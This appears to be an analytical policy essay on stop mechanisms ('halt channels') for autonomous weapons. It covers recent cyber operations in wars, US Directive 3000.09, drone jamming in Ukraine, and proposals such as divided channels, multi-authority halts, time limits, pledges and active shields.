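The 2022 invasion mostly fits Kostyuk and Zhukov's finding. Bateman finds that Russian cyberattacks may have helped modestly at the start and did negligible damage after that. The American operations are harder to reconcile with the finding, at least if the officials are right. But Kostyuk and Zhukov measured the usual effect of many attacks over the course of a war, while the Americans prepared a few attacks for one moment and had aircraft ready to exploit them. A study of the usual effect could easily miss a few attacks like these. If one cyberattack in a thousand doubled the next day's violence and the rest did nothing, the average increase would be 0.1%, far too small to notice in the records of a war.

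It seems that cyberattacks rarely matter once a war is under way, but that a well-prepared one can sometimes help in the first hours, as part of a much larger attack on a weak opponent. The evidence for this early benefit relies heavily on the attackers' own accounts. Erica Lonergan, who has studied cyber escalation, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were close to ideal cases for this use of cyber operations, and she would not draw conclusions from them about a conflict with China.

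### Did the chance to disable cause the attacks?

This evidence supports one part of the argument about halt channels, which is that attackers try to disable an opponent at the outset. They combine these attempts with physical force. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), Senator Roger Wicker said that each of the American operations had included cyber effects from the beginning of planning. A government with access to an enemy's halt channel would probably want to use it in the same way.

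According to the argument, access also makes a government more willing to attack, but these cases offer very little evidence on that point. Russia had massed an invasion force around Ukraine over several months, and it is hard to imagine that the ability to disable some satellite modems decided the matter. The raid on Caracas followed months of military pressure and the seizure of oil tankers, and RUSI names access to Venezuelan oil as one of Trump's main aims. Before the attack on Iran, Caine said, the US spent 30 days moving forces into the region. No official named the chance to disable the enemy as a reason for any of these attacks, but that is weak evidence that it played no part, because a government whose decision did depend on a secret exploit would have every reason to keep quiet about it.

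The timing of the attack on Iran is more informative. According to Uren, it depended on intelligence, some of it gathered by cyber means, that Khamenei would meet senior officials at his compound on Saturday morning. The attackers had to strike while the officials were together, a pressure similar to that of having to use an exploit before it expires. The opportunity seems to have determined when the war started, after leaders had largely decided to start it.

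Wargames suggest the same order of events. Fischerkeller describes six crisis games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016 for government experts and senior leaders. In five of them the players used offensive cyber operations only after they had attacked with conventional weapons, often because they feared that hacking would escalate the crisis. Real attackers have since used cyber operations first, or nearly first. The likeliest reason for the difference is that they had already decided on war, while the players were still trying to avoid it. (Attitudes may also have changed. The players in Schneider's later games were much readier to use an exploit.)

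These wars also do not show whether two sides would each strike for fear that the other might. Neither Ukraine nor Venezuela was about to attack the country that attacked it. Hegseth portrayed Iran as a growing threat, but he did not claim that the United States had struck just before Iran would have. The closest situation in the bargaining example is the one-sided case, where a strong state wants something and an exploit makes it easier to take. Even there, the United States could have jammed or bombed the same defences without an exploit, so losing its access might not have changed its decision to attack.

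A list of wars, however long, cannot show whether the ability to disable an enemy makes war more likely. Suppose that in 100 crises one side can disable the other, and it attacks in five of them. In another 100 crises neither side has this ability, and one side still attacks in five. The ability would then have made no difference to the chance of war, even though every war in the first group might open with a disabling attack. A test would also have to count the crises in which a state could have disabled its enemy but held back, and most of those stay secret. A few become known. At the same Senate hearing Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, said that adversaries were placing disruptive tools inside American infrastructure to hamper military deployments in a crisis. She named the intrusions known as Volt Typhoon, which the American government attributes to China and which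 have not led to war so far.

The public record also leaves out failures. An attacker whose exploit did nothing has no reason to announce it, and the victim may never notice. Planners drop some cyberattacks before trying them, as the Americans did in Libya in 2011. Successes now become public more easily. *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (Defense One, 2026) notes that American leaders have become more willing to describe cyber operations in public, though without much detail. One senator told officials he hoped some details would come out because the publicity might attract recruits. Much is known about the Viasat attack mainly because it hit a company with thousands of customers in countries at peace. If it had hit only a military network, both governments might have kept it secret.

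Governments can also distort the record by blaming an enemy for failures that had other causes. When most of Venezuela lost power in 2019, Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, while most experts blamed a fire and years of neglect. A government whose automated weapons stopped working in a war would have a similar motive to blame the enemy, whether or not its own engineers were at fault.

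## Whether armed forces keep stop mechanisms in automated weapons

No attacker in these wars seems to have triggered a stop mechanism in an enemy weapon, and few weapons may have had one. Rules written in peacetime require armed forces to keep some way of stopping their automated weapons, but an army under heavy jamming does better with weapons that don't need to receive commands.

### What the American directive requires

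Some of the most detailed public rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

Such a weapon has to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A weapon could comply without any halt channel. A timer and a map of the permitted area might be enough, as long as the weapon stopped attacking when the time ran out or it left the area. An enemy couldn't stop it with a forged order, because it would have no way to receive one, though he might be able to make its clock or navigation give false readings. But the owner couldn't shorten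 the time limit once the weapon was in use.

The controls must also give operators "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions. The directive doesn't specify whether deactivation has to work at a distance, after launch or through jamming, so a switch on the launcher might satisfy this rule.

The Pentagon's February 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, come closest to requiring a stop mechanism. Under the "governable" principle, the Pentagon will build AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The word "deployed" suggests that a switch on the launcher is not enough. But the principle covers only unintended behavior. It does not require a means of stopping weapons that are working as intended, which an owner needs after a ceasefire.

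The directive requires a human override only for "operator-supervised" weapons, in which an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Developers have a reason to choose the operator-supervised category, because these weapons can skip the review if they only defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles. An island drone guarding its own base might qualify, but one that roamed the coast looking for ships probably would not. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

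The directive deals less well with false halts. Its definition of a failure is broad enough to include them, since it covers any loss of intended function and lists jamming, enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes. But the directive defines minimising failures as reducing attacks on the wrong targets to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An official working from this text would probably look much harder at the risk of a drone sinking a ferry than at the risk of an enemy's stop command keeping a fleet in port.

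The directive requires protection against tampering and hacking, in proportion to the harm that "unauthorized parties" could do, and testing against enemies who adapt. A tester who took these requirements seriously would try to forge a stop order, although the directive does not specifically mention this attack.

### The revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered an annual review of it (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the annual review puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and no new version seems to have been published since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

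The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor and correct them. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system that American troops depend on. Together, these demands would give the owner a stop mechanism that nobody else can use. That aim is sensible, but it restates the always/never dilemma without solving it. The memorandum suggests using "contractual clauses or other means" to prevent interference, but a contract will not restrain an adversary.

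Some U.S. lawmakers are also pressing the military to field more of these weapons. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that stresses human judgment and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

It is unclear how much the existing rules affect real projects. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Monitoring matters because someone has to notice that a weapon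 is misbehaving before they can stop it. Four officials said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and the office that teaches those tenets had filled only three of its ten posts. However, the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the group included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, so the survey does not show that anyone has left out a stop mechanism.

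### Rules outside the United States

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. The declaration, which is not legally binding, closely follows the "governable" principle. It asks states to adopt safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system. NATO's principles for military AI contain a similar clause. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, NATO's principles also call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the British standard is "appropriate human oversight". A commander who thinks carefully before launching a weapon that he can't call back could meet either standard.

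In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" ones, and it listed among their characteristics that they cannot be terminated once activated. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list before the ban applies, any off switch would make it acceptable. A government could then comply by fitting a stop mechanism that an enemy could easily trigger, which may be worse for crisis stability than fitting none.

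The talks have since moved towards weaker rules. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian report based on the Washington Post, says that American and Russian delegates had several safeguards removed from the draft at the end of a negotiating session in September 2026. These included requirements that a human verify targets chosen by AI and that systems work "predictably" and "reliably". The reported cuts do not directly concern stop mechanisms, but a weapon that an enemy can halt is hardly reliable, so the reliability requirement might have given negotiators a way to raise the problem. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, which relays the same story, adds that the talks are advisory and that delegates planned to meet again in November to decide whether to seek a treaty.

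Diplomats may have overlooked the problem because they discuss its two halves separately. Vignard noted in 2017 that one group of UN experts met on autonomous weapons and another on cyber operations, with almost no overlap in attendance. The weapons experts would want an off switch, but the people best able to explain how an enemy might trigger it were in the other group. Participants in the weapons talks did acknowledge in 2016 that the risks from cyber operations needed more attention. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap, since it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. Vignard reports that its drafters left them out because they urgently needed a policy on robots, which cyber questions would have delayed.

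### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given both armies a strong reason to build weapons that depend less on radio. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by watching video from its camera. A jammer near the target can cut off the video or the pilot's commands during the final approach, and hills or buildings can do the same as the drone descends.

One solution is to let software finish the attack. The pilot picks a target on his screen, and the drone keeps tracking it after the link fails. Another is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers cannot affect the signal in the cable, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

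| How the drone gets to its target | Effect of jamming the radio link | Whether the operator can still call it off |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers by radio throughout | The attack usually fails | Only while the link works |
| Pilot chooses the target, software finishes the attack | Little, once the software has locked on | Only while the link works |
| Pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable | None | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
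| Drone searches and attacks with no link | None | No |

Reliable figures on hit rates for these designs are hard to find, as neither army has much reason to publish its misses. The estimate that drones cause 70% of Russian casualties, which The Korea Times also carried, does not show how many drones were used or how they navigated. Главком reports that both sides increasingly rely on autonomous strike systems, but gives no numbers.

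A hypothetical example shows why the software is attractive. Suppose jamming breaks the link in 60% of attacks, and drones hit half the time with the link and never without it. Then 20% of attacks succeed. If the software lets drones hit 40% of the time after the link fails, the overall rate rises to 44%, and the same number of drones does more than twice the damage.

In this example, the software does not reduce the owner's chance of getting a stop order through, because jamming would block the order in 60% of attacks with or without it. But the software does remove an unintended safeguard, because a drone that lost contact used to miss and now often hits.

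Losing the ability to call off an attack matters little if the software takes over only at the end of the flight. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, so the pilot would have little time to change his mind anyway. A weapon that searches for hours without a link is far more dangerous to its owner, because the war may end or a ferry may sail into the area while it searches.

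The operator of a fibre-optic drone controls it until it hits. An enemy would find it hard to halt, since sending a false order would require reaching the cable or the control station, and cutting one cable stops only one drone. The island could use such drones near its beaches but not for long patrols at sea. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably would not cover a fibre-optic drone flown this way. The directive also excludes mines, many of which their owners cannot switch off remotely.

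### Weapons that lose permission to fire

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests withdrawing only some of a weapon's permissions when it loses contact, instead of stopping it completely or letting it carry on as before. If its link drops and its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, for instance, it might lose permission to attack but still be allowed to navigate, keep watching a target or fly home.

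Oktenli focuses mainly on what happens when conditions improve. If a link returning for a second, or one clean position reading, is enough to restore full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon can fire by switching his jammer on and off. Oktenli would therefore remove permission at once when conditions worsen, but restore it only after the weapon has had good information for some time, other sensors have confirmed it, or an operator has given new approval.

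He raises the objection that an enemy who knows jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack will jam all the time and operate in safety. He replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that letting a weapon attack on bad information "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon could still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed.

This deals well with the danger of mistaken attacks but only partly answers the objection. Drones that can watch a landing force but can't shoot at it do little to stop it. In the earlier example, the island needed 500 of its 1,000 units to defeat a landing, so at least half would have to keep permission to attack ships while the enemy was jamming. This may be achievable, since a large ship close to a beach is easier to recognise than a soldier in a wood.

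Slow recovery also makes it easier for an enemy to keep a weapon halted by jamming, an effect that Oktenli does not calculate. Suppose the enemy jams for ten minutes in every hour. A weapon that regains permission immediately is out of action for those ten minutes. One that first needs 30 minutes of good information is out of action for 40, and one that needs 50 never recovers.

### Why an owner might leave out a stop mechanism

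An owner might build a weapon without a stop mechanism because jamming would make the mechanism useless, because it would cost too much or slow the weapon down, or because the enemy might trigger it. Only the last reason comes from the problem that the island's generals face, and an outsider looking at the finished weapon could not tell which reason mattered.

The evidence for jamming is the strongest. Armies in Ukraine have changed their drones in ways that make sense only if the radio link often fails, and the loss of the stop order looks like a side effect. The popularity of fibre-optic cable also suggests that the pilots are not trying to get rid of control. They accept shorter range and extra weight to keep a working link. (They want it mainly for aiming, so this does not prove that they care much about calling drones off.)

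The revised American targeting doctrine cites "the speed of future warfare" and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons that completely autonomous systems may be needed, according to NDTV. The doctrine also anticipates a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a human monitors.

The need for speed is a good reason to stop requiring approval before each shot, since waiting for approval delays every shot. It is a poor reason to remove a stop mechanism, because checking for a stop order causes almost no delay. A stop order may come too late to prevent the first mistake but still prevent later ones. If a faulty gun with a 20-round magazine fires every three seconds and its operator takes ten seconds to react, he will be too late to stop the first four shots but can prevent the other 16.

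Cost could lead armed forces to leave stop mechanisms out of cheap weapons. Vincent reports that the mission of the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive things with cheap ones. If a secure receiver added $50 to a $500 drone, the same budget would buy about 9% fewer drones. But a drone steered by radio already has a receiver, so adding a stop order should cost little. Leaving out the stop mechanism would save more on a drone that otherwise needed no radio. No public source shows an army doing this to save money.

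Strategic Air Command's refusal to put destruct devices on its missiles is still the clearest precedent for leaving out a stop mechanism for fear that an enemy would use it. No official seems to have publicly given the same reason for leaving one out of an automated weapon. The closest statement is the White House memorandum's order that no company or adversary may be able to disable military AI, which shows that the American government worries about others gaining that ability. But the memorandum calls on agencies to secure the systems, and removing the government's own means of stopping them would be hard to reconcile with its requirement that they be controllable.

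The memorandum may have been aimed at American companies at least as much as at foreign hackers. Earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic had asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful and tried to label it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Although the dispute was about permitted uses rather than a hidden switch, a government that depends on a supplier's software may fear that the supplier will withdraw it during a war, which would affect troops much as a stop triggered by an enemy would.

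The lack of a public statement is only weak evidence that no one fears an enemy could trigger a stop mechanism. An official who thought an enemy could halt his drones would be foolish to announce it, while officials worried about jamming can speak freely because everyone already knows that radio links can fail. The fear may therefore be more common than public statements would indicate, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

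### The danger to the owner

A force that nobody can stop is dangerous to its owner. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of U.S. Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but that humans would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (quoted by AP, June 2026). Testing can provide some of that confidence, but the owner also needs a way to intervene when testing has missed a fault, as American Patriot crews did in 2003 after their system had shot down friendly aircraft.

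Removing the stop mechanism would also leave an enemy other ways to break into the weapon. Before American forces receive an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. If the owner sends new software by radio, an enemy who broke into the update system could use it to halt the weapons or turn them on their owner. The attacker on Viasat's network similarly used ordinary management commands to disable modems. If the weapons did not respond to a stop order, their owner would have to shoot them down.

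Such openings may also become easier to find. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, machines competed to find and patch flawed code within seconds instead of the usual months, according to Vignard. Such tools help defenders too, but only if they can get the corrected software to their weapons in time.

The objection about ceasefires is harder to meet with better engineering inside the weapon, because no amount of testing lets a drone detect that the war has ended. Leys's scenario of a submersible that sinks a cruiser after a truce involved only a few weapons. Suppose the island has 200 drones at sea when both governments agree to stop fighting, and none can receive the news. If each has a 1% chance of finding and attacking a ship before its fuel runs out, there is an 87% chance of at least one attack. The neighbour could not easily tell such an attack from a deliberate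 breach of the ceasefire.

A fixed time limit helps with a ceasefire if it is short. If every drone stops attacking after six hours, the governments can set the ceasefire to begin six hours after the last launch. If the drones stay out for two weeks, people may go on dying for two weeks after everyone wanted to stop, or the owner may have to tell the enemy where the drones are.

Whether these dangers outweigh the risk of an enemy triggering a halt depends on when the owner compares them. Suppose a serious fault that a stop mechanism would contain has a 1% chance of occurring each year, or nearly 10% over ten years. If there is a 10% chance of war in that decade, and a 20% chance that the enemy could then trigger the halt, the chance of a hostile halt is 2%. On these figures, the owner should keep the mechanism unless losing the use of the force would be more than about five times as bad as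 an uncontained fault.

In a severe crisis, the chance of war in the coming weeks might be 50%, which would put the chance of a hostile halt at 10%. Even if heavy use had raised the chance of a serious fault to 1% over the same weeks, a hostile halt would be ten times as likely. Officers who approved the stop mechanism in peacetime might now want to disconnect it, even though they would be sending out more drones than ever and would most need a way to call them back.

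## Proposals for keeping a stop mechanism without rewarding a first strike

Officers who expect an enemy to use their stop mechanism will want to disconnect it at the start of a crisis, so a good design must be one they would leave switched on. Each of the following proposals has to reduce what an attacker can expect to gain while leaving the owner able to stop his own force. An owner who had removed the mechanism, or had sent Frankel's disable code, could no longer do that. No armed force has publicly tested any of these proposals on a halt channel.

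### Dividing the halt channel

The island could split its 1,000 weapons into ten groups of 100, each with its own headquarters, codes and receivers, to get the resilience that Schneider finds in networks of many small nodes. Suppose the enemy has a 50% chance of getting into any one group's channel, and the ten chances are independent. He would then have about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of stopping all ten groups and about a 5.5% chance of stopping at least eight. If one channel served the whole force, he would have a 50% chance of stopping everything.

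However, the enemy would still stop half the force on average. Dividing the channel makes the outcome more predictable, which helps the island only if it can defend itself with part of its force. The table shows the chance that the enemy leaves the island with too few working weapons.

| Weapons the island needs, out of 1,000 | One channel, 50% chance of entry | Ten channels, 50% each | One channel, 20% chance of entry | Ten channels, 20% each |
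|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 5.5% | 20% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 50% | 38% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 800 | 50% | 95% | 20% | 32% |

An island that needs 800 of its weapons is better off with a single channel. One that needs 500, as in the earlier example, gains a little from having ten channels if they are easy to enter and a great deal if they are fairly hard to enter. In the bargaining example where each side can halt the other, a peaceful division is stable only if the exploits' reliability is 0.25 or less. If both sides divided their channels, and each resulting channel had a 50% chance of being entered, the reliability would fall from 0.50 to 0.38 if each side needed half its force. That is still too high, but the reliability would fall to 0.055 if each side needed only 300 weapons. Having spare weapons therefore matters about as much as dividing the channels.

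The owner's stop order also has to travel over ten links. If each works 99% of the time, the order reaches all ten groups only about 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a single link to all the weapons. At least nine groups will still stop 99.6% of the time, whereas no weapons stop if the single link fails. But one weapon that keeps operating can break a ceasefire. If all 1,000 weapons are at sea, and each one that misses the order has a 1% chance of attacking a ship, the chance of at least one attack is about 1% with a single link and 6% with ten.

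These figures assume that the groups' receivers are compromised independently, which is not true if they share software. If there is a 10% chance that every group's receiver contains the same flaw and that the enemy has found it, the enemy's chance of stopping the whole force rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Ten different receivers would be expensive, and Vignard warned that varied software makes weapons harder to operate together. But with two designs, each in half the force, a single flaw could stop at most 500 weapons, and the island could defeat a landing with the rest.

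Someone might also tamper with the receivers at the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss the same danger for AI chips with a built-in processor that would let rival countries check how the chips are used. They suggest thoroughly testing a small random sample of finished devices. Testing one in every 1,000, for example, would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. The tampering that matters most to the island would be easier to find. If someone had altered half of its receivers and inspectors took apart ten at random, they would have a 99.9% chance of opening at least one altered receiver. Inspectors could still miss a mistake in the design, since every receiver would match the plans.

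### Requiring several authorities to agree

In the earlier example of three authorities, each with a 10% chance of falling under enemy control, requiring any two to agree cut the chance of a forged stop order to 2.8%. Requiring all three would cut it to 0.1%, but the enemy could then block a genuine order by capturing any one of them, and the chance of that is 27%. Requiring two out of three looks like the better compromise.

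Waiting for two of three authorities to reply need not be slower than waiting for one. Suppose each authority is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 20 minutes to check the facts and reply. A single authority then takes ten minutes on average, and so does the second reply out of three, because there is no need to wait for the slowest authority. Waiting for all three takes 15 minutes on average. These averages assume that the delays are independent, but one raid on the telephone network could delay all three replies. Even ten minutes is far too long for some faults, such as the faulty gun in the earlier example, which would have emptied its magazine within a minute.

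The number of approvals could therefore depend on how many weapons the order stops and for how long. The owner might let one officer hold a single group for ten minutes, and require two of the three authorities for anything longer or larger. An enemy who had stolen that officer's code could then stop 100 weapons for ten minutes, which is too short to land an army. The receivers would have to reject repeated holds, or the enemy could keep renewing them. This design is weakest when a weapon has a real fault, because if jamming blocked the second approval, the weapon would start attacking again after ten minutes.

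Requiring several authorities to approve a halt also gives little protection against deception if they all rely on the same information. Three officers who read the same false report that the drones are attacking civilians will probably all approve the halt.

Aarne and Petrie consider having two hostile blocs share control of a chip. Each bloc would make a security processor for it, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs didn't match, so neither bloc could use a secret backdoor on its own. On a weapon, though, this rule would let either bloc disable the weapon by causing a mismatch. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if one bloc made the control processor for the other's chips, it might be able to restrict them through a deliberate flaw. A weapon's receiver should therefore let the weapon keep working when the authorities disagree, and the owner should choose all of those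 authorities.

### Limits set before launch

A weapon with a built-in clock and map can stop itself after a set time or outside a set area, without a link that an enemy could jam or use to send a forged order. This might be enough to satisfy Directive 3000.09. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its future AI, argues that such limits may be fairly hard to deceive and easy to agree on. A geofence, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area, needs only the weapon's location, while a lock that prevents a first strike has to detect whether a war has begun and who started it. The paper's example is a Minuteman III that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace.

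An enemy could still stop a drone that relies on satellite navigation by sending a fake signal that places it outside its permitted area. The effect would be the same as forging a stop order. The time is harder to fake, because an ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a second in six hours and so needs no outside signal to correct it. Time limits are therefore less vulnerable to enemy interference than area limits, though area limits do more to protect civilians outside the area, such as those on a ferry in the next strait.

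Shorter time limits require more launches. To keep 200 drones at sea around the clock, the island would need 800 launches a day with a six-hour limit and 2,400 with a two-hour limit. It could extend the limit by radio instead, but an enemy could then stop the drones by jamming the signal, as with weapons that halt when they lose contact. Drones that fly home for a new activation don't have this weakness, but they spend more time at a base that the enemy can bomb.

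A time limit set before launch cannot account for an unexpected ceasefire. If launches are evenly spaced, drones with a six-hour limit will have an average of three hours left when the ceasefire is announced. Delaying the start of the ceasefire would give them time to reach their limit, but it would not help a commander who learns at noon that the drones he launched at eleven are mistaking a hospital ship for a troop carrier.

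A time limit works better alongside a stop order than in place of one. Because the limit will end the attack eventually, the owner can accept a stop order that sometimes fails to get through, and so can require more approvals to make it harder to forge.

### Pledges to leave halt channels alone

Another approach is to persuade the enemy not to attack the channel. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) describes two such proposals for nuclear weapons. In 2014 Richard Danzig of the Center for a New American Security urged the United States, China and Russia to commit firmly to not attacking each other's nuclear command systems. He worried that hacking might weaken mutually assured destruction, the stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. A writer named Malcolmson revived the idea in 2018. He argued that the three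 countries might save money on modernising their nuclear defences, and might eventually share intelligence about outsiders trying to steal or disable nuclear technology.

American and Chinese authors wrote together about cyber threats to nuclear command in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021). Talks between American and Russian experts produced six recommendations for the two governments, according to Common Dreams. No public proposal seems to extend a pledge of this kind to the channels used to halt conventional weapons.

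There is a good argument for doing so, because each side benefits if the other's weapons can still be stopped. If news of a ceasefire doesn't reach the island's drones, the most likely victim is one of the neighbour's ships. If the neighbour's spies frighten the island into removing its stop mechanism, the neighbour may later be attacked by drones that nobody can stop. Frankel made much the same argument for destruct devices on missiles.

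However, the neighbour would get this benefit when stopping accidents and ending wars, while the exploit is most useful for starting a war. A government that had decided to invade would probably accept some stray drones later in exchange for facing no drones in the first six hours.

Patell and Guest analyse a similar temptation in a formal model, in which a state promises not to use a future advantage against its rival. The state keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. In the basic version of the model, the rival can't tell from the promise whether the state is peaceful, because an aggressive state would make the same promise to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A state that broke its promise would probably suffer mainly through damage to its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to make it keep its word, partly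 because voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to an adversary and won. But they are considering an advantage large enough to dominate every other country. The island's drones are a much smaller prize, so reputation might matter more.

The island would also have trouble checking that the neighbour was keeping the pledge. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce missile launches, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) calls the agreement a model of how technical measures can survive extreme political tension. Each side could see the other's launches and compare them with the announcements. The island couldn't check for an intruder's code this way, because the code is hidden and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there. Inspectors looking for exploits on the attacker's side would have to see its most secret tools.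 Even for missile launches, a plan for a joint centre to exchange data failed because of disputes over missile defence and trust.

A pledge that nobody can verify may still help slightly. In the illustrative figures, a state that has no exploit and sees a 50% chance that its enemy can halt its weapons will attack if it puts the chance of being attacked above 67%. If a pledge lowered that 50% to 25%, the threshold would rise to 74%. Proof that the enemy had no exploit would raise it to 83%.

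The pledge's scope would also be hard to define. Where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, as the Carnegie Endowment says some do, a promise to leave nuclear command alone would put ordinary military targets off limits. A ban on every way of stopping an enemy's drones would include jamming, which no army is likely to give up. A narrower ban on forged stop orders seems more realistic, but it would protect only weapons that keep working when their link fails.

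A country can do some of this work without relying on the enemy's promises. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) notes that an American defence law for 2022 requires a "fail-safe" review of nuclear weapons and of their command and warning systems. A similar review of automated weapons could include an attempt to forge a stop order.

### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

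In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to meet by November for a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they planned to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

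Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, saying that Xi had called on the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

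None of these accounts mentions halt channels or a ban on attacking nuclear command. As Bessent described it, the agreement covers who starts an operation but not whether anyone must be able to stop it. It also wouldn't prevent an attacker from triggering a halt in the enemy's forces, since one human officer could order the halt and another could send the landing force.

The leaders also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue would be a natural place to raise Danzig's pledge. However, they set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had expired in February (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear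 risks* (2026)).

The alert channel could be useful beyond its stated purpose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, one analyst expects it to cover AI agents that break into networks in the other country, and another says that any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. If an agent that nobody had directed got into the island's halt channel and stopped its drones, a prompt explanation from the neighbour might prevent a war. But a neighbour that was about to invade would have strong reason to send the same explanation.

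### Weapons that cannot strike first

Because promises are weak, Patell and Guest also look for ways to make a first strike difficult, or harmful to the state that launches it. They worry that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from acquiring AI powerful enough to threaten the rival's survival. They discuss two mechanisms that would also be relevant to the island's problem.

Patell and Guest take the idea of an *active shield* from the engineer Eric Drexler. It is a weapon with built-in constraints on its offensive use. In the strictest version, it can fire only after an enemy has attacked. *Automatic degradation* would punish a first strike by locking or destroying some of the attacker's own important assets when credible evidence of the strike appeared. They give the example of a kill switch on the power supply of military data centres, and see a partial precedent in the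 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

If active shields prevented the neighbour from attacking first with missiles and landing ships, the island would have little to fear from a hidden exploit against its stop mechanism. The island could leave the mechanism in place, and the neighbour wouldn't have to prove that it had no exploit, as it would under a pledge.

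Patell and Guest set demanding conditions, however. Rivals would need to be confident that the locks were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the owner wasn't building other weapons without them. The locked weapons would also have to be a large part of the owner's forces. To meet that condition, the neighbour would have to find a way to lock its crewed ships and its soldiers, which seems close to impossible. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today, and "far from obvious" that it should. They add that an imperfect shield might still be useful if it made a first strike likely to fail.

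The owner of an active shield would still need a stop order to halt the weapons once an attack had unlocked them, unless the weapons could also detect that the war was over.

### Whether the constraint becomes a target

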